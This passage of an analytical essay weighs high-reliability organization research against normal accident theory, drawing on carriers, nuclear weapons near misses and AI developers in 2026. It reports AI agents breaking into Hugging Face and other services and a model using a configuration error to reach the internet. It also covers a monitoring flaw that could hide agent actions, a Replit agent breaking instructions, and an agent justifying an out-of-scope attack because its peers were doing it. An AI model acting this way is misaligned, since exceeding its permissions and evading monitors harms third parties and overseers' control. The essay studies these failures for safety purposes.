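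An observer can also mistake a useless custom for a cause of safety. Roberts repeats a story, probably untrue, about an officer who inspected a gun crew before the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one soldier stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that a soldier used to stand that way to hold the horses. Roberts expects high-reliability organizations to have similar leftover customs. The Berkeley researchers knew little about the organizations' history, so they could not easily have identified these customs.

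In 1990 Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically on tens of thousands of occasions but did not. Dulac and colleagues rightly object that almost any organization would qualify. One that carries out a million dangerous operations a year and has a hundred disasters has still avoided disaster 999,900 times. A useful definition would compare an organization's accident rate with the rates of organizations that do similar work.

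### The objection that the safe systems are loosely coupled

The most serious objection is that the Berkeley group did not study the kind of system Perrow had in mind. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it by dividing the airspace into sectors and separating the phases of flight, with limited, controlled handovers between them. The distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct mistakes. If one plane is catching up with another at 60 miles an hour, a gap of five miles leaves five minutes. If two planes are flying straight at each other at 500 miles an hour each, the same gap leaves only 18 seconds, so controllers also separate opposing traffic by height.

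Leveson and colleagues make a similar argument about carriers. The Berkeley group observed them in peacetime, when the crew could delay or divert a plane, and could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Dulac and colleagues write that the safety of such simple, loosely coupled systems "seems to support Perrow's arguments rather than contradict them."

Leveson and colleagues add that these systems were unusually well understood. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing." If that is true, the systems have little interactive complexity, because Perrow was concerned with connections that people do not know about. The space shuttle was at the other extreme. It had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, either alone or if a backup also failed. At any time, NASA was flying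 it with more than 3,000 waivers for problems with these components that engineers had not completely resolved. Leveson and colleagues also think the practices of high-reliability organizations depend on stable technology, which AI companies may not have.

The objection changes how to interpret what the researchers saw on deck. A junior sailor can safely stop a landing without understanding the whole system because there is little other traffic at sea, so stopping is almost always the safe choice. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly towards a plane taking off from a crossing runway, and this has led to near collisions. Local authority works best where designers have provided an action that is safe for everyone, as became clear when Waymo's cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco.

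Overlapping checks have a similar limit. They catch random mistakes, such as one team setting an engine wrongly, but they don't help if the design is wrong and every check confirms that people followed it. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still above the surface. The signal was normal, and the legs, software and engines all did what their specifications required, so a second copy of each would have done the same.

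Leveson and colleagues use such cases to draw a wider distinction between reliability and safety. A part or organization is reliable if it keeps doing what it is supposed to do, and safe if nothing unacceptable happens. A factory that reliably produces chemicals is still unsafe if it poisons its neighbours, while a factory that never opens is safe even though it produces nothing.

Leveson and colleagues' argument is strong for air traffic control. It is weaker for carriers, which the Navy loads with as many planes as it can despite the extra danger on deck. The 1987 article also says that nobody, on or off the ship, can know the content and order of every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. The *Carl Vinson*'s crew had tried to install a computer system that required nearly complete knowledge of how the ship worked, which proved almost impossible to supply. These observations are compatible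 with La Porte and Consolini's remark if "technical" refers to the equipment, because the crew could understand every cable and engine without anyone understanding how all their jobs fitted together. A carrier may therefore be a complex organization with simple machinery, so Leveson and colleagues go too far in calling it loosely coupled and simple.

They also leave the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant off their list of systems the group studied. Nuclear plants are Perrow's standard example of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, so it would be the most relevant case. But one plant's good record proves little, because most plants would have one even if accidents across the industry were frequent enough to matter.

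The carriers' safety record is open to dispute. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* cites Navy figures showing losses of 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but these figures cover the whole Navy and are not adjusted for the number of planes or flights. Engineering probably explains part of the decline. After 1946 the Navy introduced angled decks, which required crews to relearn launching and landing, and later a system of lenses and radar to guide pilots down. Dulac and colleagues say that carrier landings still have a high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities.

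The Berkeley findings may also apply mainly to peacetime. In combat, safety competes with speed and the aims of the operation. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Dulac and colleagues treat this as a sign that combat worsens high-reliability performance, although they found no statistics comparing carriers in peace and war. Most companies are closer to the wartime case, because they exist to make or sell something and safety limits how they can do it. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station, while its managers said that safety came first.

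The two schools recommend some of the same practices. Dekker and colleagues list the methods Roberts found one organization using to deal with complexity, including keeping functions separate and getting information directly from its source. Separating functions is a form of decoupling, and the operators at Three Mile Island lacked direct information. The two schools disagree about systems that remain complex and tightly coupled after these methods have been applied, and the Berkeley cases provide little evidence about such systems.

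### La Porte's reply

La Porte thought his critics had misread the project. In his view, the group had tried to explain how some organizations keep accidents very rare, and had not claimed that good management could rule them out. Bourrier reports that in 1994 La Porte described his work as a follow-up to Perrow's and rejected the idea that the two competed. Perrow disagreed. Rochlin had already regretted the name "high reliability" and would have preferred "reliability-seeking", because the original name suggested a fixed standard that an organization either meets or misses.

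The group's publications support this reply. In the 1987 article, the group estimated a rate for serious errors and did not claim they were impossible. La Porte later warned that the features he had observed might be necessary but not sufficient for high reliability. The group also never considered NASA a high-reliability organization, so the shuttle disasters do not refute its findings, though they show how few organizations those findings cover.

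Once La Porte has given up the claim that accidents can be ruled out, he and Perrow disagree mainly about how low the accident rate can go. Both accept that it cannot reach zero in some systems. La Porte thinks skilled people can push it far lower than Perrow expected, but Perrow thinks that in complex, tightly coupled systems they cannot push it low enough to justify the risk of a catastrophe.

Perrow also suspected that the Berkeley researchers had lost their objectivity by spending so much time with their hosts. The worry is reasonable, since they thanked the Navy as a "gracious host" in its own journal, although the same article reports the shortened training and the grounding. Perrow's evidence had the opposite bias, because he worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong, and these rarely record the mistakes that a colleague on another radio channel caught in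 time.

### Sagan's test on American nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, turned these differences into an organized dispute with his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He called the Berkeley view optimistic and Perrow's pessimistic, and tested both against the history of American nuclear weapons. In outline, he derived these predictions from them:

| Subject | High-reliability research | Normal accident theory |
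|---|---|---|
| Leaders' goals | Leaders put safety first and pay for it | Safety competes with other goals, such as readiness for war |
| Backups | Overlapping parts make the whole more reliable | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
| Authority and training | Trained people on the spot handle surprises well | Training cannot cover interactions that nobody has imagined |
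| Learning | Organizations learn from accidents and near misses | Fear of blame and secrecy distort the lessons |

The safety record of nuclear weapons seemed likely to support the optimists. The US military had strict discipline, generous budgets, several layers of backup and constant drills, and no weapon had detonated by accident. However, a few decades without a catastrophe were consistent with both theories, so Sagan looked for near misses and studied how the military behaved before and after each one.

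On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighter aircraft carrying nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun. After a call to Duluth revealed the mistake, an officer drove onto the runway to stop the planes.

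This incident had most of the features of a system accident. An alarm meant to protect weapons from saboteurs almost sent those weapons into the air, because it interacted with a wiring fault at another base while everyone was expecting an attack.

The most serious case involved a backup safety measure for the American base at Thule, Greenland, which had a large radar to detect Soviet missiles coming over the North Pole. The Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby so that, if contact with the base failed, the crew could report whether it was still there and prevent a false alarm. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. On 21 January 1968, seat cushions that the crew had placed near a heating vent caught fire. The crew bailed out, one of the seven men died, and the plane crashed on sea ice a few miles from the base. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium,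 but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the radar when it crashed, the base and the bomber that was supposed to check on it would have gone silent together, as they might after a Soviet attack. The backup could then have caused the false alarm it was meant to prevent.

The bombs' safety design worked. The American standard requires that, if the explosive in a weapon goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear explosion larger than that of four pounds of TNT be less than one in a million. This is a valuable guarantee about one component, but it has no bearing on how officers thousands of miles away would have interpreted the silence from Thule.

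The third near miss began on 9 November 1979, when data from a training exercise entered the live computerised warning system. Screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado, at the Pentagon and at other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the plane meant to carry the president in a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars that would have picked up real missiles, found that none had detected any, and ended the alert within minutes.

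The military then set up a separate facility for tests, so that exercise data would not mix with real warnings again. This decoupling was sensible, but seven months later the screens showed an attack twice in one week. The warning centre continually sent test messages to check that its communication lines worked. These had the same form as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A computer chip costing less than a dollar failed and replaced some of the zeros with other digits. Bomber crews started their engines in response to a false alarm that the system's own checks had produced.

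Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Readiness had often taken priority over safety, backups had created new dangers, and organizations that wanted to protect their reputations had learned less from their mistakes than they could have.

### How much the clean record proves

Leveson and colleagues note that the near misses Sagan documented can be taken as proof of luck or of a well-defended system. They count the absence of any accidental detonation as evidence against Perrow, because he had called nuclear weapons complex and tightly coupled.

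Asking what stopped each event helps separate luck from good defences. In 1979, officers checked an independent source of information, as planned, and the president would still have had to order an attack. This supports the high-reliability view. At Volk Field, an officer reached the runway in time, which suggests that the defence was weak and depended on a resourceful person. At Thule, an abandoned aircraft happened to crash on ice a few miles from the radar, which was luck rather than a planned safeguard. Had it hit the radar, leaders might still have waited for other signs of an attack, so nuclear war was far from certain. The three cases therefore do not all support the same theory, and Sagan's verdict is more convincing about how near misses begin than about how likely they are to end in catastrophe.

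The absence of an accidental detonation or launch in the roughly eighty years that nuclear weapons have existed is also evidence, but it is stronger evidence against high accident rates than against low ones. Yearly rates above about 3.7% are unlikely, because the chance of eighty years without such an event would then be below 5%. At a yearly rate of 1%, that chance would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%, so the record is compatible with that rate. But a 1% rate would also mean a 55% chance of at least one such event in the next eighty years.

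The record is much more informative about individual weapons. Assuming a deliberately low average of 20,000 weapons worldwide, eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion amount to 1.6 million weapon-years. By the same method, the yearly chance of such an explosion is probably below about two in a million per weapon. The calculation treats weapons as independent, which is roughly right for fires and plane crashes but wrong for false warnings, because a leader might believe one and launch hundreds of weapons together. The record is therefore much stronger evidence that the bombs are safely designed than that the warning system won't lead someone to use them.

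### Time to decide

The 1979 alarm ended safely partly because the officers had time. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a six-minute check leaves 24 minutes. If the screens had shown submarine-launched missiles ten minutes away, the same check would have left only four minutes to reach the president, present the evidence and get a decision.

Analysts disagree about whether automation would improve this. In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons are leaving leaders too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider a system that uses AI to detect an attack and direct a response its leaders have chosen in advance. Such a system would make it harder for an enemy to prevent a response by destroying the American leadership, but it would also remove the pause in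 which officers discovered the mistake in 1979. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, in a 2018 RAND study of AI and the risk of nuclear war, considered more limited uses, such as AI that analyses intelligence or advises commanders. Better information could calm a crisis, but an enemy might deceive the software, and leaders might trust it too soon. Faster analysis gives leaders more time only if they use the minutes saved for checking, and if each side expects the other to decide faster, both may launch sooner instead. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a person with four minutes to decide and a single recommendation from the software may have little opportunity to question it.

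## AI developers judged as high-reliability organizations

The sailors and air traffic controllers in the Berkeley studies worked with machines but made the judgements themselves. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich asked what should happen when machines make judgements too. He argued that human organizations deploy all AI systems, and that powerful technology magnifies those organizations' mistakes. He concluded that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI must work together as a high-reliability organization.

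### What Dietterich asks of the AI

Dietterich wants the AI to follow some of the crew's practices. It should monitor its behaviour, the people it works with and its surroundings for anomalies, near misses and unexpected side effects. It should detect when a problem is beyond its expertise and identify who on the team has more, so that it can pass each problem to the right person. The team should be able to understand it and predict what it will do. He also recommends combining different models so that an error in one does less harm, although later research has found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

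He would not use AI where the people around it cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales tried face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but also had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. If an officer needed two minutes to check each alarm, the checks would take about six hours per event, which a small team could manage. An officer whose body camera flags a face during an armed confrontation has only seconds, so the same software could be dangerous there.

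Dietterich also wants the AI to watch the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to halt operations when it finds them. This proposal has the same weakness as the police cameras. Suppose that one shift in 1,000 is dangerously complacent, and that the AI flags 90% of such shifts but also 5% of normal ones. In 1,000 shifts, it would raise about 50 false alarms and an average of 0.9 true ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. Halting must also be safe, which it was not for Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

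Dietterich was writing about organizations that use AI in dangerous work. AI developers now belong in this group because they run powerful agents on their own networks, often before release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models to assess the risks of this practice for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI has since adopted something close to Dietterich's first request. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) it produces and sends anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators.

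The Berkeley research suggests judging AI developers by whether they put safety before output, know nearly everything technical about their systems, learn from near misses, and let people stop work. The researchers observed these features in organizations with good records but did not prove that the features cause safety. Most of the public evidence from 2026 is about OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that publishes its failures can also look worse than one that keeps them secret.

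### Safety and output

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need. It had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, which seemed to put safety first, but Anthropic weakened the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

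A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may end up building the most powerful models. But the decision to pause now depends partly on how close competitors are, which has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is. The new policy makes Anthropic's position more like that of a carrier captain in combat, where the Berkeley findings are least certain.

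Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) runs were still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

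OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then it had blocked internet access and tested whether teams of agents could break out of their restricted environments.

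These decisions held back work at both companies. OpenAI writes that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic paused some work even though, six months earlier, it had reduced its obligation to do so. But each OpenAI pause followed a loss of control, when the company also had legal and commercial reasons to stop. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how much output either company would give up before anything had gone wrong.

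### Knowledge of the technology

AI developers clearly fail the condition of near-complete technical knowledge, because they cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do.

OpenAI also had gaps in its knowledge of ordinary software and of what its agents were doing. Campus Technology reports that before the summer, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every task in which a model used tools. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot review. They found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified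 the fixes.

OpenAI's own agents found more flaws during the September pause, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that many companies use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it created a security risk, but had not released a new version. OpenAI's engineers could have known every line of their code and still missed this danger. But deliberately searching for flaws is good practice, and a company that had not searched would have appeared safer.

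Developers also have less time to learn than the organizations in the Berkeley studies. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an essay its author describes as rough notes, points out that nuclear plants, carriers and hospitals do roughly the same thing repeatedly, and that their mistakes tend to show quickly. AI research has much slower feedback, so the essay suggests that designing new aircraft may be a better comparison than daily flight operations. It also cites, with scepticism, a hospital programme that reported reducing serious safety events to zero over nine years. Even if the result is right, it took nine years, while AI developers replace their models every few months.

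### Learning from near misses

The developers do better at learning from failures, at least in what they publish. OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face incident and let METR and Redwood conduct their own investigation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text to match changes discussed in the review. By contrast, Babcock and Wilcox sent its warning about the stuck valve to other plants only after the Three Mile Island accident.

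The same documents also contain evidence against the developers. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Perrow would warn against making too much of this, because signals always look clearer after an accident. But since July OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. This suggests that many smaller incidents had gone unnoticed or unreported. An organization preoccupied with failure would have looked for them before a large one happened.

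Learning also depends on whether employees feel safe reporting problems. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. The three said they feared the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

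Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets from its own safety staff. Still, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share may tell evaluators less, even if the dismissals were fair. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators.

### Authority to stop work, and what outsiders may publish

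The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were company decisions, unlike a junior sailor's decision to stop flight operations. A fair equivalent would be an engineer who notices something strange at night and can stop an expensive training run without asking, and who keeps a good reputation if the alarm proves false. Stopping is also safer for a developer than for Waymo or Cloudflare, because halting a training run mainly loses the company time and money.

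Outside evaluators could make it harder for managers to ignore a warning. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let such evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

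The terms vary considerably. The table below draws on The Straits Times for the OpenAI pilot and on Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* for the two arrangements at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Two researchers, accompanied on site, could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff | A broad public summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
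| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto for Anthropic; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, 2026 | The biosecurity nonprofit reviews one chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |

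METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than those of the OpenAI pilot, but they cover access and publication rather than the power to stop a training run or a release. They also followed difficult negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

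The evaluators still depend on the companies they evaluate. METR and Redwood told Reuters that OpenAI's edits had removed nothing important to their conclusions about the Hugging Face incident. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Perrow had a similar worry about the Berkeley researchers and their Navy hosts. The dependence can also be financial. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

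### How unsafe practice can come to seem normal

An organization can follow all of its safety procedures and still become less safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way this happens, which she called the normalization of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they treat the practice as normal. She developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers who feared how cold weather would affect the seals had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when others should have had to prove that it was safe.

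*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Barkett, Graham and colleagues (September 2026), applies this idea to AI companies. It identifies four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, divisions within the organization that keep information from the people who need it, and outside oversight that loses its independence. It draws on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. In the Boeing case, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because it relied on a single faulty sensor, and Boeing employees had done much of the certification work for the American regulator.

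Vaughan's theory complements Perrow's account of how small failures combine by explaining why competent, well-meaning people leave those failures uncorrected. It also applies to component failure accidents, such as those caused by Boeing's faulty sensors.

A short clean record is especially likely to create false confidence. By the same reasoning as for carrier landings and nuclear weapons, ten releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of up to about 26% per release. They are even weaker evidence about an eleventh model that is more capable than the first ten.

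The evidence for normalization at AI companies is much weaker than the evidence from the three historical cases. Barkett and colleagues point to competition, safety researchers who resigned, and companies that write and enforce their own safety rules. They also cite the Hugging Face incident, but a company that investigates a failure and publishes its findings is not treating the failure as normal. They chose the historical cases because investigators had documented them well, so the cases can show how normalization works but not how often it leads to disaster.

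Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and write that "consistency is not proof". Resignations and revised policies could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. AI failures are harder to define and measure than a worn seal, and AI companies are more aware of safety risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness alone does not help if the organization stays the same, but concede that this is hard to verify.

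One proposed test is to collect successive versions of each company's safety policies and check whether changes follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest normalization. Anthropic's February change looks like normalization on this test because it refers directly to competitors. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework after the Hugging Face incident looks more like learning, but two revisions are far too few to settle the question.

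The timing of policy changes would also, on its own, be weak evidence that competitive pressure caused them. If rivals released important models at random, on average every three weeks, the chance that at least one release fell in the month before any given policy change would be 1 − *e*^(−30/21), or about 76%. Most changes would therefore come within a month after a rival's release even if competition had no influence on them. Researchers would need to examine whether each change made the rules stricter or looser, and what reasons the company gave.

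Several of their recommendations would be useful even if companies are not drifting. They want safety staff who do not report to the managers under pressure to release a model, written replies to safety objections, and evaluators the company does not fund. They also want a company to show that a model is safe before each new stage of release, instead of continuing unless someone proves danger, which is how NASA reversed the burden of proof before *Challenger*.

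### Banks, utilities and software firms

Even a developer that met all four conditions would control only part of the danger. A bank decides which accounts a model can reach, a utility decides whether an operator reviews the model's advice, and a software firm decides whether the model can delete live data. Dietterich's refusal to use AI in unreliable organizations therefore applies to these deployers too. In 2011, before current AI models existed, American bank regulators similarly told banks to manage the risks of models they bought as well as those they built.

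A model's developer has far more influence on ordinary errors than any single firm that deploys it. Suppose that 1,000 firms use a model, that it takes ten harmful actions a year at each firm, and that the firms fail to contain 10% of them. The result is 1,000 uncontained actions a year. If the developer halves the rate of harmful actions, the total falls to 500, while a single firm that halves its own containment failures reduces the total by only half an action. However, if an update makes every copy of the model fail on the same day, only the firms' barriers limit the damage. If 10% of the barriers fail, 100 firms suffer harm, but if all the firms rely on the same defective barrier, all 1,000 do.

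The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on deployers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and that society should prepare for many possible failures instead of relying on control over a few powerful models. They favour defences close to where harm occurs. For example, a request to a model for a persuasive email often does not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can check the message for signs of fraud when it arrives.

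*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular cost of using AI, and argues that countries and firms should aim for the largest benefit net of that cost. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which almost a quarter used AI agents at least moderately, but only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them.

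Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents, while another starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only 10. *T* years after the first country starts, it has 60*T* and the second has 90(*T* − 2), so the second catches up in year six. Jackson's argument that a slower start can be worth it is convincing if accidents cause losses like these, which a country can recover from.

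That condition may not hold. Jackson starts from damaging incidents that cost millions to billions of dollars, all of which he says fall well below a national or global catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues warn that people might be unable to recover from a sufficiently large AI failure, or to understand it well enough to learn from it. A 2% yearly chance of such a failure would mean a 64% chance of at least one in fifty years. Reducing the cost of ordinary accidents would not change that figure unless the same measures also kept some of them from growing into a catastrophe.

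A utility that can run its grid without AI limits the harm from a faulty forecast and may also stop a much larger failure from spreading. But deployers have little influence over an accident that starts inside a developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face was not using them as a customer, so it had no say in their permissions or monitoring. Preventing such accidents depends mainly on the developer, but organizations that never chose to use the model also need to be resilient to them.

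## What a guarantee about a model can and cannot bound

A developer can make its own model safer, but a safer model would have helped much more in some of the accidents in finance, infrastructure and networks of agents than in others. The comparison below uses a hypothetical, perfectly aligned model, one that always does what its developers or users intend.

| Case | Did a part fail? | Would a perfectly aligned model have prevented the harm? | What stopped the spread? |
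|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Not in the ordinary sense | No, the trading programs worked as their owners had designed them | A five-second halt in futures, then returning buyers |
| Knight Capital, August 2012 | Yes, a server ran old code | No, there was no AI model | Staff, after about 45 minutes |
| Virginia data centres, July 2024 | No | No | Grid operators, who lowered the voltage |
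| AI Village contact list, mid-2025 | Yes, a model invented the list | Perhaps, unless it was an honest mistake | Nothing for four days |
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, the agent broke instructions | Yes | The owner, who restored the data |
| AWS, October 2025 | Yes, a race condition | No | Engineers, who limited requests and switched off some automation |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Yes, software crashed on an oversized file | No, the model was not defective | Engineers, who sent out a good file |
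| Amazon, December 2025 | Yes, the access permissions and perhaps the tool | Perhaps | It stayed within one service, according to Amazon |
| San Francisco robotaxis, December 2025 | Not the cars, but Waymo had too few remote staff | No | Waymo, which suspended its service |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, if the agents knowingly exceeded their limits | Probably | OpenAI, after the break-in |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Yes, a bug in the gateway servers | No | Engineers, who repaired the servers one by one |

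Alignment would or might have prevented the harm in four of these eleven cases. In all four, an AI agent took the harmful step itself, so alignment will probably matter more often as companies let agents do more. The count is otherwise a poor guide to how much alignment matters, because most of the other cases involved ordinary software or automatic equipment. In every case where something stopped the spread (last column), it was a person or a barrier outside the model.

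Misalignment and interaction are not always separate causes. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that METR called the Hugging Face break-in a "misalignment incident", and quotes one of the agents. The agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". An agent's stated reason may not be the real one, as with the Replit agent's claim of panic. But if the other agents' behaviour influenced this one, testing it alone could have missed the problem.

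### The argument that no guarantee is enough

The strong claim about model-level guarantees has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system-level catastrophe can arise from interactions between parts, even if every part behaves as intended.
2. A model-level guarantee describes one model and does not describe interactions.
3. Therefore, no model-level guarantee can set an upper limit on the probability or size of a system-level catastrophe.

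Großmann comes closest to defending all of this, arguing that alignment "does not compose": a group of aligned agents need not be aligned as a group. Developers could try to align the group as well, but the guarantee about each model would still not extend to the group, and the same problem would arise again when the group deals with people, companies and governments. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from safety engineering. It classifies alignment and safety test scores as properties of a component that are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

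An earlier and more cautious version comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). Most safety research at the time asked how one person or institution could get one AI system to do what they wanted. Critch and Krueger doubted that this situation would last, because once a developer can control a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in it, the developer will want to sell copies, and rivals will build their own. They write that if AI then makes the whole world complex and tightly coupled, Perrow's theory implies that people should expect catastrophic failures by default, while research on high-reliability organizations suggests that good management could prevent them for decades.

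Critch and Krueger leave open whether to be optimistic or pessimistic about cooperation, and they cite an example for each view. The optimistic example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The pessimistic example is the 2010 flash crash. People had years to respond to the ozone damage but only minutes to respond to the crash, so the examples fit Perrow's emphasis on slack better than they support either view in general.

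Other researchers defend parts of the claim. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) warns that interactions between agents can increase misalignment in ways that existing methods are poorly equipped to handle. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, point out that evaluators mostly test models alone and so may miss what happens when many assistants interact.

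The first premise has good support for accidents but much less for catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between an initial failure, its spread, the failure of barriers, and the loss of any realistic way to recover, and argues that evidence for one of these steps does not automatically support the others. The flash crash and the Virginia disturbance show that properly working parts can cause trouble together, but both ended within hours. The premise claims only that a catastrophe can happen this way. That is plausible, but the cases don't show how likely it is.

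The second premise is more doubtful, because how a model treats other agents is partly a property of the model.

### Teams of individually trained agents

The best evidence on this comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested that company's Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published set of principles. They gave the same business tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a consulting proposal, and were based on real cases in which American authorities had penalized companies. One, for example, was to advise a regional bank on how to increase its profits, and was based on a case in which a lender had discriminated against borrowers.

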